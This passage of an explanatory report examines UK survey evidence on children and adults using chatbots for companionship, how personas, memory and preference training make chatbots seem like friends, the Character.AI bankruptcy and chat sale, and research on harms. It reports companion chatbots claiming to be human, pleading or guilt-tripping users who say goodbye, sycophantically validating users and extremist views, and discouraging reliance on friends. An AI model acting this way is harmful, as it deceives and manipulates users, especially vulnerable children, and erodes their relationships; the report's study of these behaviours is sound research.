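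The category is also broad, since a person counted if they used AI for any one of emotional support, companionship or social interaction. Techworld BD reports that voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa were the second most common tool for these purposes, after chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone who jokes with a kitchen speaker might reasonably call that social interaction. It would be odd to group that person with someone who talks to a chatbot about depression, and only the second would count under Ofcom's question about mental-health purposes. The breadth of the category therefore makes the gap between a third and 8% much less puzzling.

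Like the 81%, Ofcom's 9% does not measure frequency. If daily use were as common among these children as among the people in the AI Security Institute's third, about 12% of them, or around 1% of all online children, would use a chatbot for company every day. This is only an illustration, because children who use chatbots tend to use them often and the adult category is much wider. But it shows that far fewer children could be relying on chatbots for company than have ever used them for it.

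Among the child chatbot users Internet Matters surveyed, nearly three times as many said that using a chatbot was like talking to a friend as said that they had no one else to speak to. The first statement is easy to agree with, because a child can notice that a chatbot writes informally and remembers their hobbies, as a friend would, without feeling any friendship. The second is about the child's own life and is harder to admit. It is also closer to Ofcom's measure, and the results are similar, at 12% for Internet Matters and 9% for Ofcom.

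The difference between vulnerable children and others is large. If a quarter of the child users were vulnerable, the overall figure of 35% and the vulnerable group's 50% would imply 30% for everyone else. Vulnerable children would then be about two thirds more likely than other children to find a chatbot like a friend. Sandle also reports greater mental-health use among vulnerable adolescents. Companionship use can therefore be fairly common in some groups even when the national average is small, as with Ofcom's 9%.

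The Autonomy Institute's figure of four in five is the hardest to reconcile with Ofcom's. People aged 18 to 24 make up about 11% of UK adults, so if 80% of them had interacted with a companion, they alone would make up nearly 9% of all adults. Ofcom found that 12% of adults of all ages had talked to an AI character. If the two surveys had counted the same thing, only about 4% of adults aged 25 and over could have talked to one, and a fall from 80% to 4% at that age is hard to believe. If Ofcom's 12% is a share of chatbot users rather than of all adults, the young adults alone would outnumber everyone Ofcom counted. The Autonomy Institute very probably included products or casual encounters that Ofcom's respondents would not have described as talking to an AI character.

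eSafety classified products by how companies mainly market them and found that 78% of Australian children had used an AI assistant and 8% an AI companion. It adds that the boundary is blurring because both kinds of product now offer memory, personalisation and human-like interaction.

The 8% is almost the same as Ofcom's 7% of online children who use chatbots for company, but this is partly a coincidence. Ofcom's figure is based on why children use a chatbot, so it includes those who talk to ChatGPT because they are lonely, while eSafety's counts children who have tried a companion app, even if only once to laugh at it with friends. The AI Security Institute found that general-purpose assistants were the most common type of AI used for emotional purposes, so a count of companion apps would miss much of the use that worries people.

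### "Both turning to them for companionship"

In the summary of its news release, Ofcom describes "children and adults both turning to [AI chatbots] for companionship". This is true of children in the sense that some of them do it. Ofcom asked about company directly, and the figure of 9% of child users is too high to be explained by sampling error alone.

The evidence about adults is less direct. The adult figures in accounts of the research are for talking to AI characters, feeling connected to them and using chatbots for mental-health purposes. A person can do any of these without wanting company. Half of the adults who had talked to a character felt connected to it, so some of them probably wanted company, but the figure does not show how many. The figures also do not include people who seek company from an assistant with no persona, which may be more common.

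Ofcom's interviews are better evidence that adults do this. They come from Adults' Media Lives, a long-term project that Ofcom runs alongside its large survey of adults. Some participants seemed to interact with AI as if it were a person, often without realising it, according to Ofcom's comments in Mad Cornish Projectionist's *While British Adults Are Less Active on Social Media, More Than Half*. Some had used it for advice on a break-up or for company while working from home, and others to plan the layout of a room or write a wedding speech. Interviews like these can show that people use AI in a certain way and what that is like, but not how common it is.

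In April, Carrigan (2026) objected in *79% of 16-24 year olds in UK use AI tools* that Ofcom's report on adults had unhelpfully equated conversation with companionship. The objection is sound, since people also talk to chatbots to practise a language or test an argument. But one of the interviews Carrigan quotes is a good example of companionship use. The interviewee works remotely, spends most of the day typing in a room with only a dog for company, and wants to feel that there is another human at the other end. Ofcom had offered this as an example of people using AI for reassurance or support, but the interviewee describes being alone and doesn't mention a problem that needs solving.

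The AI Security Institute's survey also suggests that many adults use AI for company. Its figure of one third is an upper limit, because the category also includes emotional support and social interaction. The number of adults who seek company from a chatbot could be well below that and still be in the millions.

Ofcom's phrase "turning to" suggests a trend, which a single survey cannot show. *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*, published by the Oxford Internet Institute in July 2026, provides better evidence. Florence Enock and Helen Margetts, who wrote the report behind it, found that people who use AI tools are increasingly turning to them for personal support, emotional advice and companionship. The number of users has also grown, so the number of people seeking companionship from AI would probably have risen even if the share of users doing so had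 stayed the same. The finding supports Ofcom's phrase for adults, though it doesn't separate companionship from personal support and emotional advice.

Ofcom's summary makes companionship sound more common than the children's figures show. Only 9% of children who use chatbots gave company as a reason, and schoolwork was about six times as common. Someone who reads only the summary could easily combine the 81% with the word "companionship" and conclude that most children have a chatbot companion. The figures in circulation also don't compare children and adults on the same question, so they don't support the suggestion, made by the word "both", that the two groups are alike in this respect.

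In another way, the summary may understate companionship, because people can use a chatbot as a companion without describing it that way. The pupil with the lost friend might report only homework, and some of Ofcom's adult interviewees didn't seem to notice that they were treating AI as a person. A child answering near a parent has a further reason not to mention loneliness. If Ofcom had included children who seek advice, the share would probably have been much higher, since 23% of child users had sought advice from chatbots in the Internet Matters research a year earlier. But that looser definition of companionship would also have included children who only wanted ideas for a birthday present.

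Ofcom's research suggests that about one in eleven children who use chatbots, or one in fourteen children online, uses a chatbot for company. It also suggests that some adults do, but it can't give a percentage because Ofcom didn't ask adults the question about company that it asked children.

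## How a chatbot comes to seem like a companion

Several ordinary pieces of software together make a chatbot seem like a friend. An invented exchange shows what each one adds. Maya is 15, and her best friend Ella has stopped speaking to her. On Monday evening she opens a companion app and types to a character called Robin: "Ella sat with someone else again."

### From Maya's message to Robin's reply

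The language model writes the reply by calculating how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words.) The program picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. After "I'm sorry, that sounds", the word "hard" is far more likely than "purple". The model learned these likelihoods from a huge amount of human writing, in which people often answer news like Maya's with sympathy, so it can produce a sympathetic sentence whether or not anything in the program feels sympathy.

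A model with no other guidance might continue Maya's sentence as a short story or an advice column. The app prevents this by putting a set of instructions that Maya doesn't see, called a persona, before her message. The persona might describe Robin as a 17-year-old bass player, loyal and slightly sarcastic, and tell the model to stay in character. The reply becomes "Again? Her loss. I'd have saved you a seat." A loyal 17-year-old might well write that, although a program can't save a seat in a school canteen.

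A chatbot's persona can determine whether it admits to being a chatbot. In November 2026, Phillips asked chatbots on several services, besides the Oscar Wilde character, whether they were chatbots. One on Nastia, a companion service, replied that it was "not quite human" but felt very much alive. Another on the same service claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". A character on Kindroid said it was "mostly" human and gave time travel as the reason it was not entirely so. Pi's chatbot replied that it was an AI, then added that it was "fully present" with the user. Different personas are the most likely reason the two Nastia chatbots answered differently, though Phillips published only a handful of replies and varied the wording of the question.

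The model keeps no record of Maya between replies, so the app sends it the earlier conversation with each new message. After several weeks the conversation is too long or too expensive to send in full, so an app can save short notes, such as "best friend Ella not speaking to her" and "maths test on Friday", and send the relevant ones instead. On Thursday Maya types only "dreading tomorrow". Robin's reply mentions the maths test and asks whether Ella has been in touch. To Maya, Robin seems like a friend who has been thinking about her, although the program has only looked up two notes. Without those notes, Robin might have asked who Ella was.

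Developers also train the model to write replies that people like. In a common method, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. For Maya's first message, the choice might be between "Her loss" and a suggestion that she ask Ella what is wrong. A second model learns from many such choices to give each reply a score, usually on this assumption:

Probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

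Here a and b are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A leads by one point, it is 73%. The developers then adjust the language model so it tends to write higher-scoring replies. If people usually choose warmth over blunt advice, the model becomes warmer with everyone, including users who would have been better off with the advice, and this can lead to sycophancy.

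If Maya switches to voice, she hears Robin pause and laugh, and an avatar can add a face that smiles at the right moment. Voice seems to change what people use a chatbot for. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025), a study of companion services, cites OpenAI experiments indicating that voice can more than double the frequency of casual conversation.

Until now Maya has started every conversation, but on Friday afternoon one starts with a message from Robin: "So?? How was maths?" A rule in the app triggers the message, perhaps because a saved date has arrived or Maya has been silent for a day, and the model writes it using the persona and the notes. The notification appears on her phone among those from her classmates and may be the only one that mentions the test.

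### Where companions and assistants differ

Maya could get much of this from a general-purpose assistant by describing Robin and asking it to play the part. The main difference is that before she types anything, a companion app gives her a persona, a face and a reason to come back, while an assistant usually opens with an empty text box and an offer of help.

Companies have been narrowing that difference. Qian and colleagues note that xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, added companion characters to its app in July 2025. Snapchat added a chatbot called My AI to its social media app, and the chatbot reached 150 million people, according to the Autonomy Institute. The IEEE's guidance on emulated empathy reflects the same overlap. A Tech Policy Press article recommends the guidance to regulators, but its writer chaired the working group behind it.

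The overlap creates a practical problem for schools. *Children of the Digital Age* points out that a school might approve a chatbot for vocabulary practice and that the same account might allow unrestricted role-play at home. Parents could reasonably think the school had approved both uses.

How often people visit differs between services. Qian and colleagues use the term "mixed-use companions" for services that combine at least two functions, such as friendly chat and flirtation. Users visited these 16 times a month for an average of 6 minutes, or roughly 96 minutes a month. Users of romantic and sexual sites visited only 3 times a month for an average of 5 minutes, or about 15 minutes a month.

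For assistants used as companions, the study gives a much shorter visit, between 46 seconds and 1 minute 47 seconds. These times seem to result from the method, because both match an ordinary visit of about four and a half minutes multiplied by an estimate of how much assistant use is companion-like (17.3% at the low end and 39.8% at the high end). A person who opens ChatGPT because they are lonely may stay far longer than 46 seconds.

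### The UK market

Qian and colleagues examined 110 services, mainly using web traffic data for January to March 2025. They estimated that AI companions received 46 million to 91 million UK visits a month, and found that romantic and sexual sites received 44% of visits in the UK, compared with 30% worldwide.

Romantic and sexual sites receive 5.2 million UK visits a month, according to the study. That is 44% of the visits to dedicated companion sites, which total about 12 million. The larger total of 46 to 91 million also includes an estimate of companion-like visits to ChatGPT and six other assistants. Romantic and sexual sites account for 6% to 11% of that total.

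| Period | What the figure counts | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | UK monthly visits to companion sites, plus estimated companion-like visits to assistants | 46–91 million | Qian and colleagues |
| January–March 2025 | UK monthly visits to dedicated companion sites | About 12 million | Calculated from Qian and colleagues |
| January–March 2025 | UK monthly visits to romantic and sexual companion sites | 5.2 million | Qian and colleagues |
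| October 2025 | Monthly users of English-language companion apps worldwide | 68 million | Autonomy Institute |
| Late 2025 | UK monthly users of Novi's companion service | 100,000–300,000 | SCL |

The estimate for assistants is weak. Qian and colleagues say that between 3.4% and 39.8% of assistant use is companion-like. The low figure comes from Anthropic's analysis of conversations with its assistant Claude, and the high one from an OpenAI experiment whose participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. But the bottom of the published UK range, 46 million, fits a low estimate of 17.3%, which also comes from the OpenAI experiment. Using 3.4% instead would give a range of about 19 million to 91 million, which reflects the uncertainty better.

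Even the 12 million figure needs careful interpretation, because the services the study classes as dedicated include scheduling and productivity chatbots, which few people would call companions. The figure also counts visits, so one person who returns 16 times in a month adds 16 to the total, and it barely covers phone apps. The Autonomy Institute's figure of 68 million does cover apps, but it may count someone who uses two apps twice.

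SCL's newer figure for Novi covers only one company's UK users. The company's service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide, so the UK accounted for between 1.5% and 5% of them.

Growth is even harder to measure. According to Qian and colleagues, UK visits to the larger mixed-use services were rising by 24.6% a month in early 2025. At that rate, visits would grow 14-fold in a year, so the figure probably reflects a brief surge.

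### What subscriptions and time reward

Most companion apps let anyone start talking for free and sell extra features to those who stay. Paid features include intimate and sexual conversation (Autonomy Institute) and unlimited messages (Qian and colleagues). A user has to care about the character before the upgrade is worth buying. Maya is more likely to pay for unlimited messages to Robin after a month of conversations about Ella than on the first evening. Memory, a consistent persona and a well-timed notification all help her come to care about Robin.

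Some companies openly advertise their chatbots as companions. Replika's slogan is "the AI companion who cares", and Nomi offers a companion "with Memory and a Soul". In a comment on regulation, the Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge argued that the danger comes partly from how companies design chatbots to make users believe the chatbots care. The slogans support that argument for at least these two companies.

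Some services extend the incentive to character creators. Qian and colleagues report that these services pay creators according to measures such as the number of messages a character receives, and use leaderboards and in-app currencies to encourage them further. These creators earn more from a character that users find hard to leave than from one that answers a question well and ends the conversation.

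Companies also advertise how long people stay. In March 2023, when announcing new investment, Character.AI reported that its active users spent up to two hours a day on the service. The Autonomy Institute compares this with roughly 30 minutes on Facebook or X. Two hours a day is about 60 hours a month, nearly 40 times the 96 minutes a month that the web data suggest for mixed-use services. App users may be more devoted than web users. The company's figure also probably describes its keenest users, because "up to" gives a maximum and "active" may exclude people who rarely use the service.

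But each conversation also adds to the company's costs, because every reply uses computing power, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out. Someone on a fixed monthly subscription who talks all night pays no more than someone who logs in twice a week. A company therefore has reason to encourage attachment, but also to limit free messages, run a cheaper model or show advertisements, which earn more as people stay longer.

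### Character.AI

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users can create characters with distinct personalities and publish them for others to talk to (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The founders thought users should decide what the service was for (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*), and many chose entertainment. In spring 2025, half of the ten most popular characters that Qian and colleagues identified came from anime and games, and the most popular anime character had four times as many interactions as the most popular character designed to offer care.

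Others formed close bonds with characters, and many of the users were children. In 2025, after families sued, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It said this step was in many respects more conservative than what its peers had done.

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that the platform would close without a suitable buyer. Costs were a large part of the trouble. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the bankruptcy papers show the company had made its product worse and was still spending its cash quickly.

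TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* explains that users talk to characters for weeks or months and that the company stores every exchange. On 23 November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposed terms for selling these chats. The archive covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). It included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, some with characters that posed as therapists, and linked the conversations to users' profiles and to risk scores that the company had given some users. The attorneys general argued that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests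 to delete data.

They also objected to the secrecy of the opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. A judge allowed the bid to proceed on condition that the company name the backer. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

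Character.ai announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won its platform with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The company had once been worth more than $1 billion. It denied that it was selling to a data buyer and said chats would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and histories. Under-18s' accounts and data would not transfer. Both deals need the court's approval, and the hearing is due on 7 and 8 December 2026.

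Leaving out under-18s meets one of the attorneys general's main demands, but it will protect only those the company can identify as children. Many children give a false age online. Qian and colleagues cite Ofcom's finding that a third had claimed to be 18 or over on social media. Adults' conversations will still be transferred. In its announcement, the company promises high privacy standards but does not state any limit on resale.

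The company's explanation also shows why deleting the stored chats would not please everyone. Deletion protects the user's privacy, but it removes the character's record of Ella. For someone attached to a character, those chats are part of what makes it the same character.

### What children believe they are talking to

Young children distinguish chatbots from people more carefully than adults might expect. Ying Xu and colleagues (2025) studied which mental abilities 119 children aged 4 to 8 attributed to their partner in a storytelling activity. Each child's partner was an AI chatbot, an adult in the room or an adult heard through a speaker. Including the adult heard through a speaker helps separate the effect of a chatbot not being human from the effect of it having no visible body.

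Children of the Digital Age reports that the children generally thought the chatbot had some ability to think and act, but less capacity for feelings and sensations than an adult they could see. The difference between human and chatbot was less clear when they could only hear the adult. Young children may therefore distinguish people from machines partly by sight. A spoken companion removes that visual clue, and an avatar substitutes for it. The study had about 40 children in each group, if the groups were equal, so it could easily have missed small differences. It also provides little evidence about teenagers.

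In *Using Without Understanding* (2026), Antonia Rosada and Nicole Krämer found a similar mixture of beliefs among German primary school pupils. The pupils could use a chatbot even though their explanations of AI had considerable gaps. They also showed selective anthropomorphism, granting a chatbot some human qualities and denying it others. A child might believe that a chatbot can think but know that it can't feel pain. Such a child would correctly say that the chatbot isn't a real person, so asking only that question would miss most of what the child believes.

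Most of the pupils thought the chatbot genuinely wanted to help them, and many trusted it to solve problems and tell the truth. They were less sure it could keep a secret, and the Character.AI sale suggests they were sensible to doubt it.

### Why knowing may not be enough

Believing that a chatbot wants to help is more relevant to friendship than believing it can feel pain. A child who doesn't believe a chatbot can feel pain can still treat it as a well-meaning friend. Maya may know that Robin is a program, but she may also know that it answers at midnight, remembers Ella and never sits with someone else. These observations about what the app does are true, and would still be true if she learned more about language models.

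People also respond socially to things they know are not people. Children comfort teddy bears, and adults apologise to voice assistants. A child has to imagine a teddy bear's side of the relationship, but a chatbot replies to what the child has just written, so the relationship takes much less imagination to keep up.

The Autonomy Institute's survey of young adults points the same way. Only one in four of those surveyed trusted their AI companion "completely" or "quite a bit", yet about half of those who had used one were regular users. Some people evidently return to companions they don't much trust. But trust and attachment are different, and a regular user may simply enjoy the stories.

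Knowledge can still help. A child who understands why Robin always takes her side may give "Her loss" less weight and ask Ella what happened. Finding out whether that understanding also weakens attachment would require a study that measured both in the same children over time.

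## Harm from a conversation, as distinct from harmful content

Ofcom's discussion paper considers both harmful content and harmful conversations. Harmful content is a message that is bad in itself, such as instructions for self-harm. A conversation can also do damage through its pattern over time, even if it contains no such message.

Robin's "Her loss" illustrates the difference. It is a kind thing to say to Maya once. If Robin's replies express the same attitude every evening for two months, Maya may give up on Ella without ever asking what was wrong. A moderator who read the messages one at a time would still find nothing to delete.

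### How much of a conversation a check needs to see

When a chatbot talks about sex with a child, the harm is mostly in the content. In spring 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's "digital companions" on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp would talk about sex with users, even children (Mishra and Warr, 2025, *Engineered for Attachment*). An explicit message to a 12-year-old is harmful whatever came before it, so a filter could block it if the company knew the user's age. But a chatbot can also approach the subject gradually, with compliments, then a shared secret, then a question about kissing. Most of those messages would pass a filter because the warning sign is the direction of the conversation.

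A chatbot that always takes the child's side against friends is much harder to detect. Children of the Digital Age gives the example of a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle disagreements and comes to rely on it instead of talking to the friends involved. Suppose Maya is right in half of her quarrels with Ella. A chatbot that always supports her is wrong half the time, but any single reply might be correct, so someone would have to check its replies across many quarrels to find the bias.

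Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described AI companions that presented themselves as the only ones who could truly understand the user and claimed that family or friends would not. A human reader might object to a single message like that, but it contains no word that a filter would normally block.

A chatbot that pleads with its user to stay falls between these cases. "Please don't leave" is an ordinary line in a ghost story, but it becomes pressure when the chatbot sends it to a child who has just typed that dinner is ready. A check for this kind of pressure therefore has to cover at least two messages.

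Harmful content and harmful conversation therefore differ in degree. The text and the user's age are enough to identify harm from an explicit message, while one-sided advice may become noticeable only over weeks. Ofcom can act only on harms that the Online Safety Act covers, regardless of how many messages it takes to identify them.

### Sycophancy

A sycophantic Robin agrees with Maya whether she writes that she was right or wrong to ignore Ella's text, even though nothing about the text has changed.

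Training on people's choices between replies can turn a slight preference for agreement into a fixed habit. Suppose people choose the agreeable reply over the candid one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Under the scoring formula described earlier, the agreeable reply then scores 0.41 points more (the natural logarithm of 1.5). A common training method moves the model towards this result:

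New odds = old odds × e^(score difference / β)

Developers choose β to limit how far training moves the model from its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds of the model writing the agreeable reply rather than the candid one grow by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that started by agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 98% of the time, even though four in ten people preferred candour. Real training rarely reaches this theoretical result, and it also rewards other qualities, such as accuracy. But the example shows that training can produce a flattering model without anyone asking for one.

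OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model after concerns that it was validating negative emotions and reinforcing harmful beliefs, according to *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism. The report also cites an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT was ten times more likely to respond affirmatively than critically. That ratio alone is a poor measure of sycophancy, since much of what people tell a chatbot needs no contradiction.

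Better evidence of what sycophancy does to people comes from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations. One lasted three weeks and used a sample that matched the US census. Sycophantic AI gave people emotional support and boosted their self-esteem immediately, but it also changed how they approached their closest relationships, and over time dealing with other people came to feel harder and less rewarding.

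This is close to the worry about Maya. Robin could harm the friendship without criticising Ella, because Ella sometimes disagrees and may seem like hard work by comparison. The experimental design makes it more credible that the AI caused the change. But three weeks is a short time in a friendship, and a sample that mirrors the whole population can't show whether a 12-year-old would react more strongly than a 40-year-old.

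### Goodbyes that keep people talking

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested a much more visible kind of pressure in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, the Harvard working paper that Ofcom highlighted. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three collections, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations. An app can therefore often tell when someone is about to leave.

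The researchers then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each chatbot, after which the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies per app, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative. The share judged manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish, a wellness app.

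The well-known figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps, or 374 replies out of 1,000. The paper's abstract gives it as the share for all 1,200 farewells, but that share is 31% when Flourish is included. The differences between apps are more informative than either average. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave, and its maker is a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras at the time. But money can't be the whole explanation, because Chai, PolyBuzz and Talkie all carried advertisements, and Chai had a far lower rate than the other two.

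The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six replies, chosen at random, and the participants could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit that used this tactic | Average further messages | Average further time |
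|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye (the comparison group) | – | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| A demand for an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| A complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| A plea that the chatbot needs the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

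(In a further 3.2% of the manipulative replies in the audit, the chatbot ignored the goodbye. The experiment didn't test this tactic. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.)

Children of the Digital Age reports "sixteen times", which comes from dividing 3.60 messages by 0.23. De Freitas and colleagues themselves write "up to 14x". The figures are compatible if 14x describes the increase, since the extra 3.37 messages are between 14 and 15 times 0.23.

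"Up to" refers to the largest effect of any tactic, measured by messages. It is so large partly because people in the comparison group, who got a friendly goodbye, hardly ever wrote again. Measured by time, the same tactic kept people about six times as long, an extra minute and 22 seconds. The hint was one of the less common tactics in the audit. Weighting the five tactics by how often the apps used them gives an average of about 1.5 further messages, between six and seven times as many as the comparison group sent.

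The researchers read 250 of the conversations that people continued and found that about three quarters of these participants restated their intention to leave, many of them politely. One person whom Jessie had begged not to go replied, "You take care of yourself too." Curiosity explained why the hint worked, and anger explained many of the short replies to the other tactics, but enjoyment explained none of the effect. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one.

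The total of 3,458 adults is slightly misleading because 1,137 of them never talked to a chatbot. They only read a short farewell exchange and rated the app. On a 100-point scale, their average intention to stop using it was 74 after the grabbed arm, 70 after the plea, 46 after a neutral goodbye and 43 after the hint. The researchers detected no harm to the company from the hint, the tactic that kept people longest, so companies have a reason to prefer it.

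People who notice the trick seem to resist it. In a 2026 talk with the same title as the paper, De Freitas reported that perceiving a manipulative intention reduces the effect of curiosity. Children may be slower to perceive it, though this is a guess. The participants were adults, in their forties on average, in a paid study with a chatbot they had just met. A child who has talked to Robin for months might find it harder to leave, or might be so used to the pleas that they no longer work. De Freitas and colleagues leave adolescents to future research. No children took part in the audit, and some of the apps it tested may have changed since 2025.

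### The urge to look after a chatbot

De Freitas has since proposed a reason why pleas might work on people who know a companion well. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) starts from attachment theory, the psychology of bonds such as a child's to a parent. A person who is attached to someone tries to stay close to them, feels distress at separation, seeks comfort from them under stress and draws enough security from them to face the world. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions do all four.

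The newer part of the idea is what De Freitas calls caregiving-system capture. People tend to look after anything that seems to need them, as parents do with a crying baby. A companion that simulates distress at a goodbye appeals to this tendency as well as to the user's own need for comfort, so someone who leaves loses a source of comfort and also feels that they are abandoning the companion. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* distinguishes such a companion from a simple comforter because it appears to need care as well as give it.

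The 2025 experiment provides little support for this idea. The most direct appeal for care, the plea that Jessie needed the user, had the smallest effect of the five tactics. Guilt did not explain any of the extra messages either. But the participants had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to depend on a closer relationship.

Interviews with long-term users fit the idea better. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, participants said their companions often expressed needs, which made them feel responsible for the companions' wellbeing. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. These accounts show that some users feel this way, though people who agree to an interview about a difficult relationship may have had worse experiences than most. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also lists a tendency to make users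 protective as a potentially harmful trait, but describes its account of causes and effects as speculative.

Children do look after machines. *Children of the Digital Age* describes the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet of the 1990s that children checked regularly. Its care was simple, and feeding it may even have helped prepare children to look after a real pet. An AI companion, however, can generate messages that express a need just when the child wants to leave and that refer to the child's own life.

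### The reinforcement of extreme beliefs

Agreement can be more dangerous when the user's complaint is about a whole group of people. Dukić and colleagues tested this for ISD, with funding from the AI Security Institute. The ten systems they tested were six mainstream assistants, three companions (Character.ai, Nomi and Replika) and Arya, a chatbot from the fringe social network Gab.

Two analysts each held nine conversations with every system, covering three subjects (antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants) at each of three stages. The simulated user was curious or aggrieved at the first stage, already held extreme views at the second, and wanted to act on them at the third. The 180 conversations had up to ten prompts each and produced about 1,800 replies. Both analysts scored every reply for risk from 1 (none) to 5 (critical), and a score of 4 or more counted as high-risk.

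| System | Type | High-risk replies out of 180 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | Fringe assistant | 162 | 4.2 |
| Nomi | Companion | 22 | 2.2 |
| Gemini | Assistant | 14 | 1.9 |
| Replika | Companion | 6 | 2.2 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 5 | 1.6 |
| LLaMA (Meta AI) | Assistant | 3 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | Assistant | 2 | 1.4 |
| Grok | Assistant | 2 | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT | Assistant | 0 | 1.4 |
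| Claude | Assistant | 0 | 1.1 |

The nine mainstream systems produced 54 high-risk replies out of 1,620, the "one in thirty" reported in news coverage. The rate was about one in sixteen for companions and about one in fifty for assistants. But Nomi and Gemini produced two thirds of the high-risk replies, so whether a product is a companion or an assistant is not a reliable guide to how it will behave.

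One in thirty is the share of individual replies, so a user is more likely to see at least one such reply over a whole conversation. If the 54 replies had been spread at random, 29% of ten-reply conversations would have included at least one. The true share of conversations is probably lower, because similar replies tended to follow each other, and it can't be more than a third, since there were 162 mainstream conversations.

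Average risk rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the tenth reply. On ISD's scale, 2 is still low risk. Nomi's average rose much more, by 1.5 points. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes a conversation about the harm that feminism supposedly does to men, in which Nomi defended feminism less and less until it concluded, "I will no longer defend feminism". A moderator who saw only that sentence might take it for an ordinary opinion and miss that the chatbot had given up its position under pressure from the user.

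The most common failing was "uncritical validation", ISD's term for replies that affirm the user's assumptions without challenging them. This is very close to sycophancy. Almost half of Nomi's replies and 42.5% of Replika's were mainly of this type, compared with 3% to 7% for ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. None of the ten systems encouraged violence, and even Arya argued against it.

ISD reports that support for conspiracy theories was the most common harm in the high-risk replies. That is true of the ten systems together, but Arya produced 104 of the 121 cases. In the mainstream systems, encouragement to take political action, such as joining a protest, was about as common as these cases. Some of this encouragement would be legal and, in another conversation, harmless.

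### From the tests to a risk for children

Treating these results as evidence of a risk to children means assuming that children have such conversations and that chatbots behave with ordinary users as they did with the analysts. It also means assuming that the replies affect what children believe and that those beliefs do harm.

The analysts may have caused some of the behaviour they recorded. After two fixed opening prompts they could write their own, and ISD asked them to press harder when a chatbot began to yield, so later prompts may have been tougher than earlier ones. But the analysts questioned Claude in the same way and its risk score did not rise, so pressure from a user does not inevitably make a chatbot's responses riskier. The analysts also set up the companions' characters to be loyal, judgement-free and "edgy", which encourages agreement with shocking opinions. Part of the gap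 between companions and assistants may come from that choice, although users can also give a companion an edgy persona themselves.

A chatbot's reply may not change a child's mind. Teenagers ignore much of what they hear, and a boy who complains about girls to a chatbot may have picked up the complaint from a video and may soon forget it. But research on adults suggests that a short conversation can influence behaviour. *AI Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, cited by Children of the Digital Age, reports two experiments in which 14,779 UK adults talked to an AI for about seven minutes on average. The researchers then measured real decisions, such as whether to sign a petition. However, those experiments used AI to try to persuade people. A sycophantic chatbot mostly repeats the user's own opinion, so it is more likely to strengthen a belief than to create one.

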